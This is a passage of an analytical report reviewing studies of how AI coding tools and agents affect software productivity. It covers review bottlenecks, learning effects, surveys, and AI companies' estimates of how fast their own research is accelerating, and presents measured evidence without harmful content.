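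### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so the results are probably better than most companies could expect.

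Before the order, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attributed part of this rise, a 1.46-fold increase, to AI after comparing each developer with coworkers in the same months. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows as people use AI more.

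The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met their target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. None of this measures how useful the extra code was, and the longer changes may just be more verbose.

Code review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold as the company's developers produced more and the workforce grew. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

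| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people wrote comments on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on only slightly more pull requests. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The company had got around the limit on its reviewers' time without making careful review much faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a written comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

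The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work did not rise. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier overall. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against a gradual one, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and fewer people were reading the code.

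Lighter human review also occurs outside this company, though it may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 open-source projects, mostly from AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The difference disappeared when every contributor was weighted equally, so it came mainly from a few contributors who submitted many pull requests.

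### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies suggest that human attention is scarce once AI makes code easy to write. But at He and colleagues' company, pull requests rose more than commits, whereas with Demirer and colleagues' supervised agents they rose much less than commits. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer changed about 2.2 times as many lines, made 1.5 times as many commits and opened 1.8 times as many pull requests. One possible reason for the difference is that the company had made pull requests the target. Another is that it let more changes through without a person's review, while the developers on GitHub shared no such policy.

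The company data that He and colleagues used include nothing on releases, customers or sales, so they also miss the step between pull requests and releases, where Demirer and colleagues found the largest remaining loss. If the number of merged changes doubles, customers may get twice as much or almost nothing new.

AI raised output by 44% in the company's projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. This result fits the slowdown that METR's first trial found on large, old projects. Review queues can't explain METR's slowdown, though, because METR timed the developers' own work on each task.

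### Is it really a bottleneck?

If the bottleneck explanation is right, AI's effect should shrink at each later stage, and on GitHub it broadly did. But the effect could also shrink simply because developers put more work into each release or project. If a team that used to put five improvements into each monthly release now puts in ten, its output has doubled but its number of releases hasn't changed. Similarly, a developer can do twice as much work on one project without starting a second. Demirer and colleagues considered whether AI leads people to split work into smaller commits, which would make the later gains look too large. Larger releases would make those gains look too small, and counting releases can't show whether they got larger.

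Their measure of releases makes this worse because it counts, for each week, how many of a developer's recent projects had published at least one release. A project that went from weekly to daily releases would therefore show no increase.

Another possible explanation is that the added output has little value. The large gains among people who rarely code fit this explanation, as do the apps with hardly any users. Those apps had already passed through every stage of production, so a queue for review or release can't explain why so few people use them. Demirer and colleagues point out that developers may have skipped the testing and polishing that make an app worth using. In that case, a bottleneck still exists, but it lowers the quality of the apps rather than their number.

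The apps could also be good but hard to find. People have limited time for apps, and only a limited number can appear near the top of a store's search results. If slow discovery is the problem, apps released in 2025 should gain users in their second year more quickly than earlier apps did at the same age, whereas most will stay unused if they are poor.

Delay could explain part of the gap in releases too. The effect of supervised agents on releases built up over 30 weeks, while the effect on commits appeared at once. A large project might need a year to turn extra code into a finished version. Following the same developers for another year would help distinguish a delay from a bottleneck, since a delay should fade and a bottleneck should last until someone removes it.

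The most direct test of whether a stage limits output is to speed it up and see whether output rises. The company in He and colleagues' study came close to this when it began letting AI approve some code changes. Waiting times fell and the number of merged pull requests kept rising, which suggests that human review had been limiting how many were merged. But other things changed in the same months, including the AI models, and nobody measured what reached customers.

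Review can't have been the main bottleneck for the developers Hua studied, even if it was at that company. They merged nearly all their own changes and still didn't clearly merge more with a higher-scoring model. If a bottleneck limited their work, it came before the pull request, perhaps in deciding what to build or explaining it to the AI.

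## Learning to use the tools and improvement in the tools

Hua measured merged work within days or weeks of each new model's release, which may be too soon to detect gains from practice. If people are still learning, they should save more time after months with the same tool and model. If the tools are immature, better software around the same model should help even people with no extra practice.

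People usually gain practice with AI while the tools and models are also improving. When ten developers from METR's first trial returned in late 2025, AI no longer seemed to slow them down, but by then they had months more practice and better models, and many open-source developers had switched to coding agents.

### Practice in METR's first trial

Before the first trial, 93% of the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR taught them to request edits to their own code, accept them and undo them, and gave them feedback as the trial went on. If inexperience had caused the slowdown, the slowdown should have been smaller for people who already knew Cursor and should have shrunk as the others used it. Becker and colleagues found that it was similar in both groups and barely changed when they left out up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI.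 It also didn't clearly shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Learning a new editor doesn't explain the slowdown either, because most developers used similar editors with and without AI, and AI still slowed them by 24%.

Only one developer in METR's trial appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and this person took about 25% less time with AI. *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, an article in the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, highlighted this result but warned that one person isn't representative. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. With both included, the estimated effect of AI on completion time for developers with more than 50 hours of experience is roughly zero.

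Two people are far too few to settle the matter. Even the whole trial only narrowed AI's effect to a slowdown of between 2% and 39%. The average developer did about 15 tasks, a sixteenth of the total, so an estimate for one person is about four times as uncertain. If tasks vary about as much for everyone, a developer for whom AI made no difference could easily appear to save 46% of their time or take 86% longer. For two developers, the range is still from saving 35% to taking 55% longer.

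Heavy users may also differ from other users, since someone who found Cursor useless would probably have quit long before 100 hours. Becker and colleagues add that heavy users may get worse at working without AI, which would make AI appear more helpful even if they were no faster with it.

Nobody could have had long practice with Cursor's agent when the trial started, around February 2025. Cursor had introduced the agent in November 2024 and made it the default that February, according to *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025).

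The trial provides less evidence about whether a better tool would have helped. Developers did use Cursor's features, with its agent used on 55% of the tasks that allowed AI and its chat on 48%. But Cursor users typically had the model write no more than a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and models can do substantially better when they write more before finishing. Becker and colleagues note that earlier trials that found gains also used few tokens, so low token use can't be the only reason for the different results.

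### Longer-term users of Claude

A much larger dataset does show experienced users doing better. Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations with Claude from one week in February, about a third of them on computing and mathematical work. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was about three points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and four when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

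Even if practice caused the whole difference, four points wouldn't save much time. In the earlier formula, p + (1 − q)T, raising the success rate q by four points on a task that takes an hour by hand saves 2.4 minutes. Practice could save more by reducing p, the time people spend prompting, waiting and checking, but the success rate doesn't measure that time.

Practice may not be why early users got better results. Anthropic compared different people in the same week instead of following the same people for six months. It acknowledges that early users may have been more skilled from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left. A better test would follow everyone who signed up in a given month, including those who later quit.

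### Microsoft's command-line agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed the same engineers over time at Microsoft, where all three authors work. In early 2026 Microsoft's engineers were starting to use Claude Code and Copilot CLI, two agents that they operate by typing instructions in a terminal window. Copilot CLI comes from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the study measured the additional gain from the new tools.

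Murphy-Hill and colleagues selected active engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January. They divided a sample of engineers who never used the agents into ten random groups, and used the groups' output over the previous 15 months to model the adopters' output. They then used the model to predict how much the adopters would have merged without the agents.

Through 29 April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests per day than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran the same analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found a difference of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%). This makes it less likely that adopters were already exceeding predictions before the rollout, but it doesn't rule out something else that changed for them in January, such as a deadline on a large product.

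Adopters' output was 29% above the prediction in February and 20% above it in March and April. Murphy-Hill and colleagues attribute the drop to noise and conclude that the gain lasted. But the gain didn't visibly grow, as it should have if people were still learning. If the two estimates are independent, output relative to the prediction could have fallen by as much as 21% or risen by as much as 8%, so a large benefit from the extra weeks of practice is unlikely. Engineers may have learned most of what they needed in January, or they may need much longer than four months.

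The study also compared each engineer's own weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more. This doesn't show that they improved with practice, because it compares use and output in the same week, and a week full of coding will tend to have more of both. An earlier study of 16,223 developers over 43 weeks, described in DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, adjusted for the time people spent coding. Murphy-Hill, who worked on both studies, and his colleagues report that the gains remained.

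Experience with an older tool may discourage people from learning a new one. Compared with engineers who hadn't used Copilot before, those who had used it in their editor had 49% to 83% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI, depending on how much they had used it. But once they had tried it, their odds of using it on at least five of the first 14 days were 12% to 15% lower. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest this is because they had a familiar tool to go back to.

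### When early gains fade

In open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the increase in commits shrank over time instead of growing as developers gained experience with the tool. He, Miller and colleagues identified 806 projects on GitHub that had added a Cursor settings file, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no clear gain afterwards. Over the whole period, the average increase was 2.6%, which could easily be due to chance.

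The code, however, stayed more complicated. A standard measure of its complexity rose by 42%, and automated checks gave 30% more warnings of possible faults. Both make later work harder, so the early speed may have caused some of the later slowdown. But He, Miller and colleagues calculate that complexity would need a roughly threefold increase, or warnings a fivefold increase, to cancel Cursor's benefit completely.

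Many developers may have stopped using Cursor. A settings file shows that someone tried it, but not that anyone continued, and half the projects had three contributors or fewer, so a project could stop using it when one person lost interest. In months when developers were still editing the settings file, the projects did produce more code. This is consistent with developers having stopped using Cursor in other months, though people may also be more likely to change their settings when they are busy.

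The 24% estimate at Microsoft includes engineers who tried an agent in January and then stopped, so abandonment alone doesn't explain why the gain lasted there. Murphy-Hill and colleagues think newer tools are one reason for the difference. People may also be less likely to give up a tool at a company that encourages its use. At Microsoft, engineers whose manager used Copilot CLI had 22% higher odds of continuing with it.

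Murphy-Hill and colleagues list *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) among the studies that found large early gains fading within months. Projects also do not seem to get steadily better at producing acceptable work with agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged fluctuated over four quarters, with no steady rise.

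### Three generations of tools

In Demirer and colleagues' data, supervised agents raised commits about three times as much as autocomplete did. The difference may reflect better models as well as better tools. The autocomplete users had the model that Copilot ran in 2022, while the agent users had 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

To separate the effect of better models from that of better tools, researchers would have to put a 2025 model into a 2022-style autocomplete, or a 2022 model into an agent. The older model would probably fail at most of an agent's tasks, so part of the gain may require both a good model and a good tool. That part couldn't be divided neatly between them.

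Autocomplete adopters were also more active before they adopted the tool, averaging about 18 commits a week compared with about six for agent adopters, and AI raised output by a larger percentage for less active people. But among the most active quarter of each sample, who averaged more than 20 commits a week, output rose 21% with autocomplete and 62% with supervised agents. The newer combination of tool and model still had about three times the effect among similarly active people.

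Demirer and colleagues also measured how the increase in commits changed with time since adoption:

| Tool | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +61% | +40% | +36% |
| Supervised agents, all | +115% | +90% | +109% |
| Claude Code | +186% | +140% | +199% |
| GitHub Copilot's supervised agent | +107% | +51% | +43% |
| OpenAI Codex, supervised | +107% | +74% | +94% |
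| Autonomous agents | +85% | +44% | +34% |

After an early period of experimentation, the gains from Claude Code and supervised Codex grew, which could mean that people were learning to use the tools. To test this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. They gained experience at the same time, so steady learning should have produced a steady rise. Instead, the effect fell, stayed fairly flat for months, and then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025.

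The model behind autocomplete didn't change during 2022, and early users' gains didn't grow after the initial spike. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice, caused the later rise in gains with agents. A new model explains a sudden improvement across many users much better than individual learning does, but this is a single episode, and changes to Claude Code itself at about the same time could have contributed.

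A new model may also change what people ask for. Demirer and colleagues cite a finding that Cursor users sent its agent 44% more messages per week after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and most of the increase was in more complex tasks. Hua found little sign that developers gave newer models different work in 2026, but that study looked at finished pull requests, which would miss harder work that developers asked for but did not merge.

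### Comparing tools at the same date

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code. Weekly merges rose by 39% at 24 organisations that had Cursor, relative to eight without it, according to a newsletter summary, RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* The share of code that developers later reversed didn't change significantly over the next six months.

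This is closer to a test of the tool, since the organisations kept the same editor and got a new way of using it. But the agent became the default in February 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Cursor let people choose Anthropic's models, so the new model may account for part of the result. The organisations without Cursor could have used the new model through other tools, which would remove some of its effect from the comparison. There were only eight of these organisations, though, so events at one or two could noticeably change the result.

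Sarkar also found that developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. This finding concerns general programming experience, so it isn't evidence that practice with Cursor helps. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reported that nearly two thirds of developers' first messages asked the agent to write code, while more experienced developers were more likely to ask for plans or explanations. Experienced developers may be better at describing tasks, or at choosing tasks that suit the agent. Either explanation is consistent with METR's finding that AI helps less on familiar work, because a developer can instruct an agent well and still work faster without it.

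During Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents, engineers merged 25% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks when they didn't, compared with 11% more for Claude Code. GitHub Copilot also offers Anthropic's models, so the software around the model could in principle account for much of the difference. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't hold the model fixed, and different engineers used each agent, perhaps for different work. They also suggest that Copilot CLI may fit Microsoft's way of working better because Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes it.

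None of these studies randomly assigned developers to different tools running the same model. Epoch AI's upgraded setup for SWE-bench Verified shows that better software around a model can improve its results, but higher benchmark scores widen the gap between scores and measured productivity unless the products people use improve too.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists have also argued more broadly that gains take time. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that companies adopting a major new technology first have to invest in things that national statistics measure poorly, such as new ways of working. Measured productivity looks too low while companies make these investments and too high later, when they benefit from them.

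Suppose a company's staff produce 100 units a year. They spend a fifth of the first year reorganising their work around AI, so output falls to 80. The next year they return to full-time production, and the new process raises output to 110. Measured productivity falls by 20% and then rises by 37.5%, although the new process is only 10% more productive than the old one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity (output relative to both labour and capital) was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once they counted hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software. In their 2018 version, they put the difference at 11.3% at the end of 2004 and described AI's effect as "small but growing". These figures show that large investments can go uncounted for many years, but they predate today's AI tools and don't measure how much companies are investing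 in reorganisation now.

The J-curve is a poor explanation for METR's slowdown. METR timed individual tasks, so its measurements wouldn't include the hours a company spends on reorganisation. Commits in the Cursor and GitHub studies don't fit a J-curve either, since they jumped at adoption and then fell back. A company could still have a J-curve overall if its engineers wrote more code per hour but spent many hours setting up the new way of working.

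### What would count against later gains

Like the claim that people need time to learn, the J-curve is testable only if someone says in advance what the investment is, how large it is and when it should raise productivity. A company could record the hours its staff spend on training and redesigning their work. If the J-curve is right, companies that invest more should have lower measured productivity at first, and higher by a stated date, than similar companies that have the same AI but invest less. If their productivity is no higher by then, or if productivity is just as disappointing at companies that invested almost nothing, something else is holding it back.

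The company in the example gives up 20 units of output and then gains ten a year, so it needs two years with the new process to break even. If it has to reorganise each time new tools make the process obsolete, and this happens after only one year of gains, its output alternates between 80 and 110. The average is 95, less than it produced before adopting AI. Rapid progress in AI could therefore delay the gains indefinitely if each new generation of tools requires people to start over.

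Individual learning is easier to test. Researchers could keep the model and the tool fixed, randomise tasks as METR did, and compare AI's effect before and after each developer's first 100 hours. If tasks varied as much as in METR's first trial, the researchers would need about 1,000 tasks, four times as many as that trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement in completion time relative to work by hand. Developers would also have to use an ageing model for months, which many would probably refuse to do.

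## Self-reports and records from AI companies

Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from surveys and from AI companies' records of their own work, because fewer developers are now willing to give up AI for a trial. Surveys depend on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI, and the companies sell the tools they are measuring.

### Three times as fast, up to twice as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

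One of these questions asked how many months the person would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of that person, working without AI, the team would need to replace them. The third asked what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the third, but the answers often didn't match, so part of the range from 1.4 to 2 comes from the wording.

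Speed can rise more than value when people use AI for low-value extra work. In another of METR's examples, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast. If the website hardly matters, the week's work is barely more valuable than before. Value can also rise more than speed, when AI lets someone do important work that was previously out of reach. METR had expected the measures of speed and value to differ even more than they did.

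### How far to trust the answers

The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same error, their threefold gain in speed would be twofold, and their estimates of the change in value would fall to between 0.9 and 1.3 times, the lowest of which is a small loss. The error may well have changed since early 2025, and the trial's 16 developers were judging time, which is easier to judge than value.

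Respondents also put the change in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If people overestimate by the same factor every year, the growth of about 50% between the first two dates would still be accurate. But they gave all three answers at once, and someone who feels that AI has improved a lot may remember the earlier tools as worse than they were. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their forecasts match their later reports.

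METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively attributes this to staff knowing about the trial and lowering their answers to allow for the usual overestimation. If so, everyone else's figures are probably too high. But the staff may have overcorrected, or they may do different work from the other respondents or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. In a future survey, METR could tell a random half of respondents about the trial before they answer. That would show how much knowing about the trial changes people's estimates, but not which estimates are right.

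METR found little support for the largest claims when it checked them. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others and couldn't judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value.

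Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though its own staff and contacts were much more likely to. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. Those with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, which fits the learning explanation, but people who like a tool are also likely to use it for longer and rate it more highly. The survey is fairly good evidence that keen users think AI has raised their speed more than the value of their work, but poor evidence of how large either gain is.

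### Estimating hours from merged code

Epoch AI had three AI models, rather than developers, estimate the work in 7,524 pull requests merged into Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read a description and a sample of every change, then estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to produce exactly that change, working alone and without AI.

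Epoch AI took the middle of the three estimates and divided it evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved work on that change. It then added up each person's hours across changes to get the amount of unassisted work that each day's output represented. The main analysis covers 41 core contributors.

| Quarter | Days of work | Days worth 12 hours or more | Days worth 24 hours or more |
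|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so the last column seems to show AI doing what an unaided person couldn't. The 2.0% for the first quarter represents only two days, but the rise since late 2025 is too large to be due to chance alone. The rise came at about the same time as the increase in commits among Claude Code users that Demirer and colleagues attributed to better models.

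These hours can still exceed the time saved. Suppose an engineer spends six hours with an agent on a change for which the models' estimate is 30 hours, and that without AI she would have written a simpler version in ten. AI saved her four hours, not 24. If she wouldn't otherwise have made the change, AI saved her no time, although the change may still be useful. Epoch AI therefore treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved.

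The estimates are also uncertain. The three models ranked the changes very similarly, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate is twice the true figure, a "24-hour" day contains 12 hours of work, which a person could do. Someone who works for three days and saves everything on the third will also appear to have done it all in one day. Both errors could have been present throughout, so they cast more doubt on the number of hours per day than on its rise. Verbose code casts more doubt on the rise, since agents may be writing longer changes than people would for the same purpose.

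### Forty-five times the code

Employees of AI companies should have less trouble with poor tools and inexperience than almost anyone, because they can use models before release and many of them build the tools. If poor tools and inexperience explained most of the gap between benchmark gains and productivity gains, the gap should be small at these companies.

Anthropic's gains are very large when measured by code output. Infobae, citing the company's securities filing, reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic had earlier reported an eightfold increase, though it may have counted differently.

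The company's models did not improve 45 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that their capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, these are the estimates:

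| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |
| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's recent progress. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

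METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. If the pace of progress has doubled and other factors explain a fifth of the increase, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then have raised the pace by about two thirds, from 1.2 to 2 times the earlier rate.

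### Why the two figures differ

Lines of code are an early product of AI research, and the pace of model improvement is one of its final results. Researchers also have to choose ideas, run experiments on scarce computers and interpret the results. On GitHub, too, lines of code increased far more than finished software did. The figure for code compares amounts, while the figure for model improvement compares rates of progress, and the two have different baselines.

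Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to estimate how much faster researchers must be working to double the pace of AI progress. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If compute had accounted for a third of past progress and kept growing as before, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, or three times as fast if compute had accounted for half. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

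Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of better methods = √(researchers' work × experiment compute)

Without extra compute, researchers must do 2.5², or 6.25, times as much work to make methods improve 2.5 times as fast. Making them improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises the requirement to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported that their own speed-up is about 12 times.

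The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak support for either figure. Using METR's figure of 1.4 instead of 2 would reduce the required increase to roughly threefold, before allowing for harder ideas. Staff reports are also a poor check. An earlier company survey of heavy users, quoted in a LessWrong thread by wunan, had a median of 2 and a mean above 3, which suggests that a few high answers raised the average. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its sample size and wording, and noted that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions.

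Cotra's calculation shows that a doubled pace is compatible with a much larger gain for each researcher. It also has no ceiling, unlike Demirer and colleagues' model of software production. In the earlier example of that model, unlimited work at one stage raised output at the next by at most 26%. If researchers' work and experiment compute substituted for each other as poorly as those stages do, no amount of AI labour could make methods improve 2.5 times as fast. So if AI caused most of the acceleration, METR's result is evidence against such a strict bottleneck in AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

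METR measured the benefit of AI by how fast benchmark results improved. If companies are training their models too heavily on tasks that programs can grade, these results will rise faster than the models' usefulness in other work, and METR's assessment can't detect this. METR considers the link between benchmark results and broader real-world capability uncertain. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum.

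### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of progress in methods, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. This material would help show whether the 45-fold increase in code shrank because something else held back the research or because much of the code added little. Without it, readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company.

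A company has reasons to want a high figure, since rapid progress attracts customers and investors. Anthropic also had a reason to want a low one, because its safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that in the private version of that report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

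### How often OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has published figures on individual research tasks, which are closer to everyday work than an index of benchmarks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

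By the earlier formula, AI saves time on average on a three-hour job only if prompting, waiting and checking take less than 142 minutes at a 79% success rate, or less than 45 minutes at 25%. The same researcher could therefore save a lot of time by using an agent on one job and lose time by using it on another the same day, even with unlimited access and years of practice.

These figures can be compared, very roughly, with METR's time horizons. On the success curve used earlier, with a slope of 0.86, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks corresponds to a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. METR's benchmark horizon for recent models is about a working week, or 16 times as long. This is a large level gap at OpenAI, which makes some of those models. Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to the tasks, while OpenAI's researchers know their own projects.

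OpenAI's figures fit a level gap without a clear trend gap, though the comparison is uncertain. On the same curve, going from 23% to 46% in seven months means that the horizon grew about 3.4-fold, doubling roughly every four months. METR's benchmark horizons double about every 3.6 months. Slopes between 0.6 and 1.2 give doubling times from under three months to more than five, so the two trends could still differ considerably. Researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. If they chose harder tasks as the models improved, the agents' real progress was faster than these figures suggest, and if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, it was slower.

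OpenAI's other evidence mostly measures activity. In September, the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set this goal, defined it and judged its own success. The median researcher using coding agents was spending over $600 a day on them by mid-August, and median use was $2,400 a day according to the November post. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day. These figures don't show how much of that output people needed, or how long they spent checking it.

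### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Outside AI companies, scientists report smaller savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK with records of how people use Google's Gemini models. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do about a fifth more of the same work. Much of the study's team works for Google or Google DeepMind.

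More of the scientists reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than reported that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved to physical experiments and validation. Hall also reports, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that AI helps less in the laboratory. Scientists also spend considerable time checking AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests.

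The bottleneck explanation predicts a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, but such a backlog doesn't mean that discovery has stalled. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test 8. With AI it thinks of 20 and tests 10. Its backlog now grows by 10 a month instead of 2, although it tests 25% more hypotheses than before. The extra hypotheses might also be worse than the old ones, in which case the laboratory loses little by not testing them. To find out, it could add equipment or technicians and test a random sample from the backlog. If those hypotheses succeeded as often as the ones it would normally have tested, the shortage of experiments was holding back useful work.
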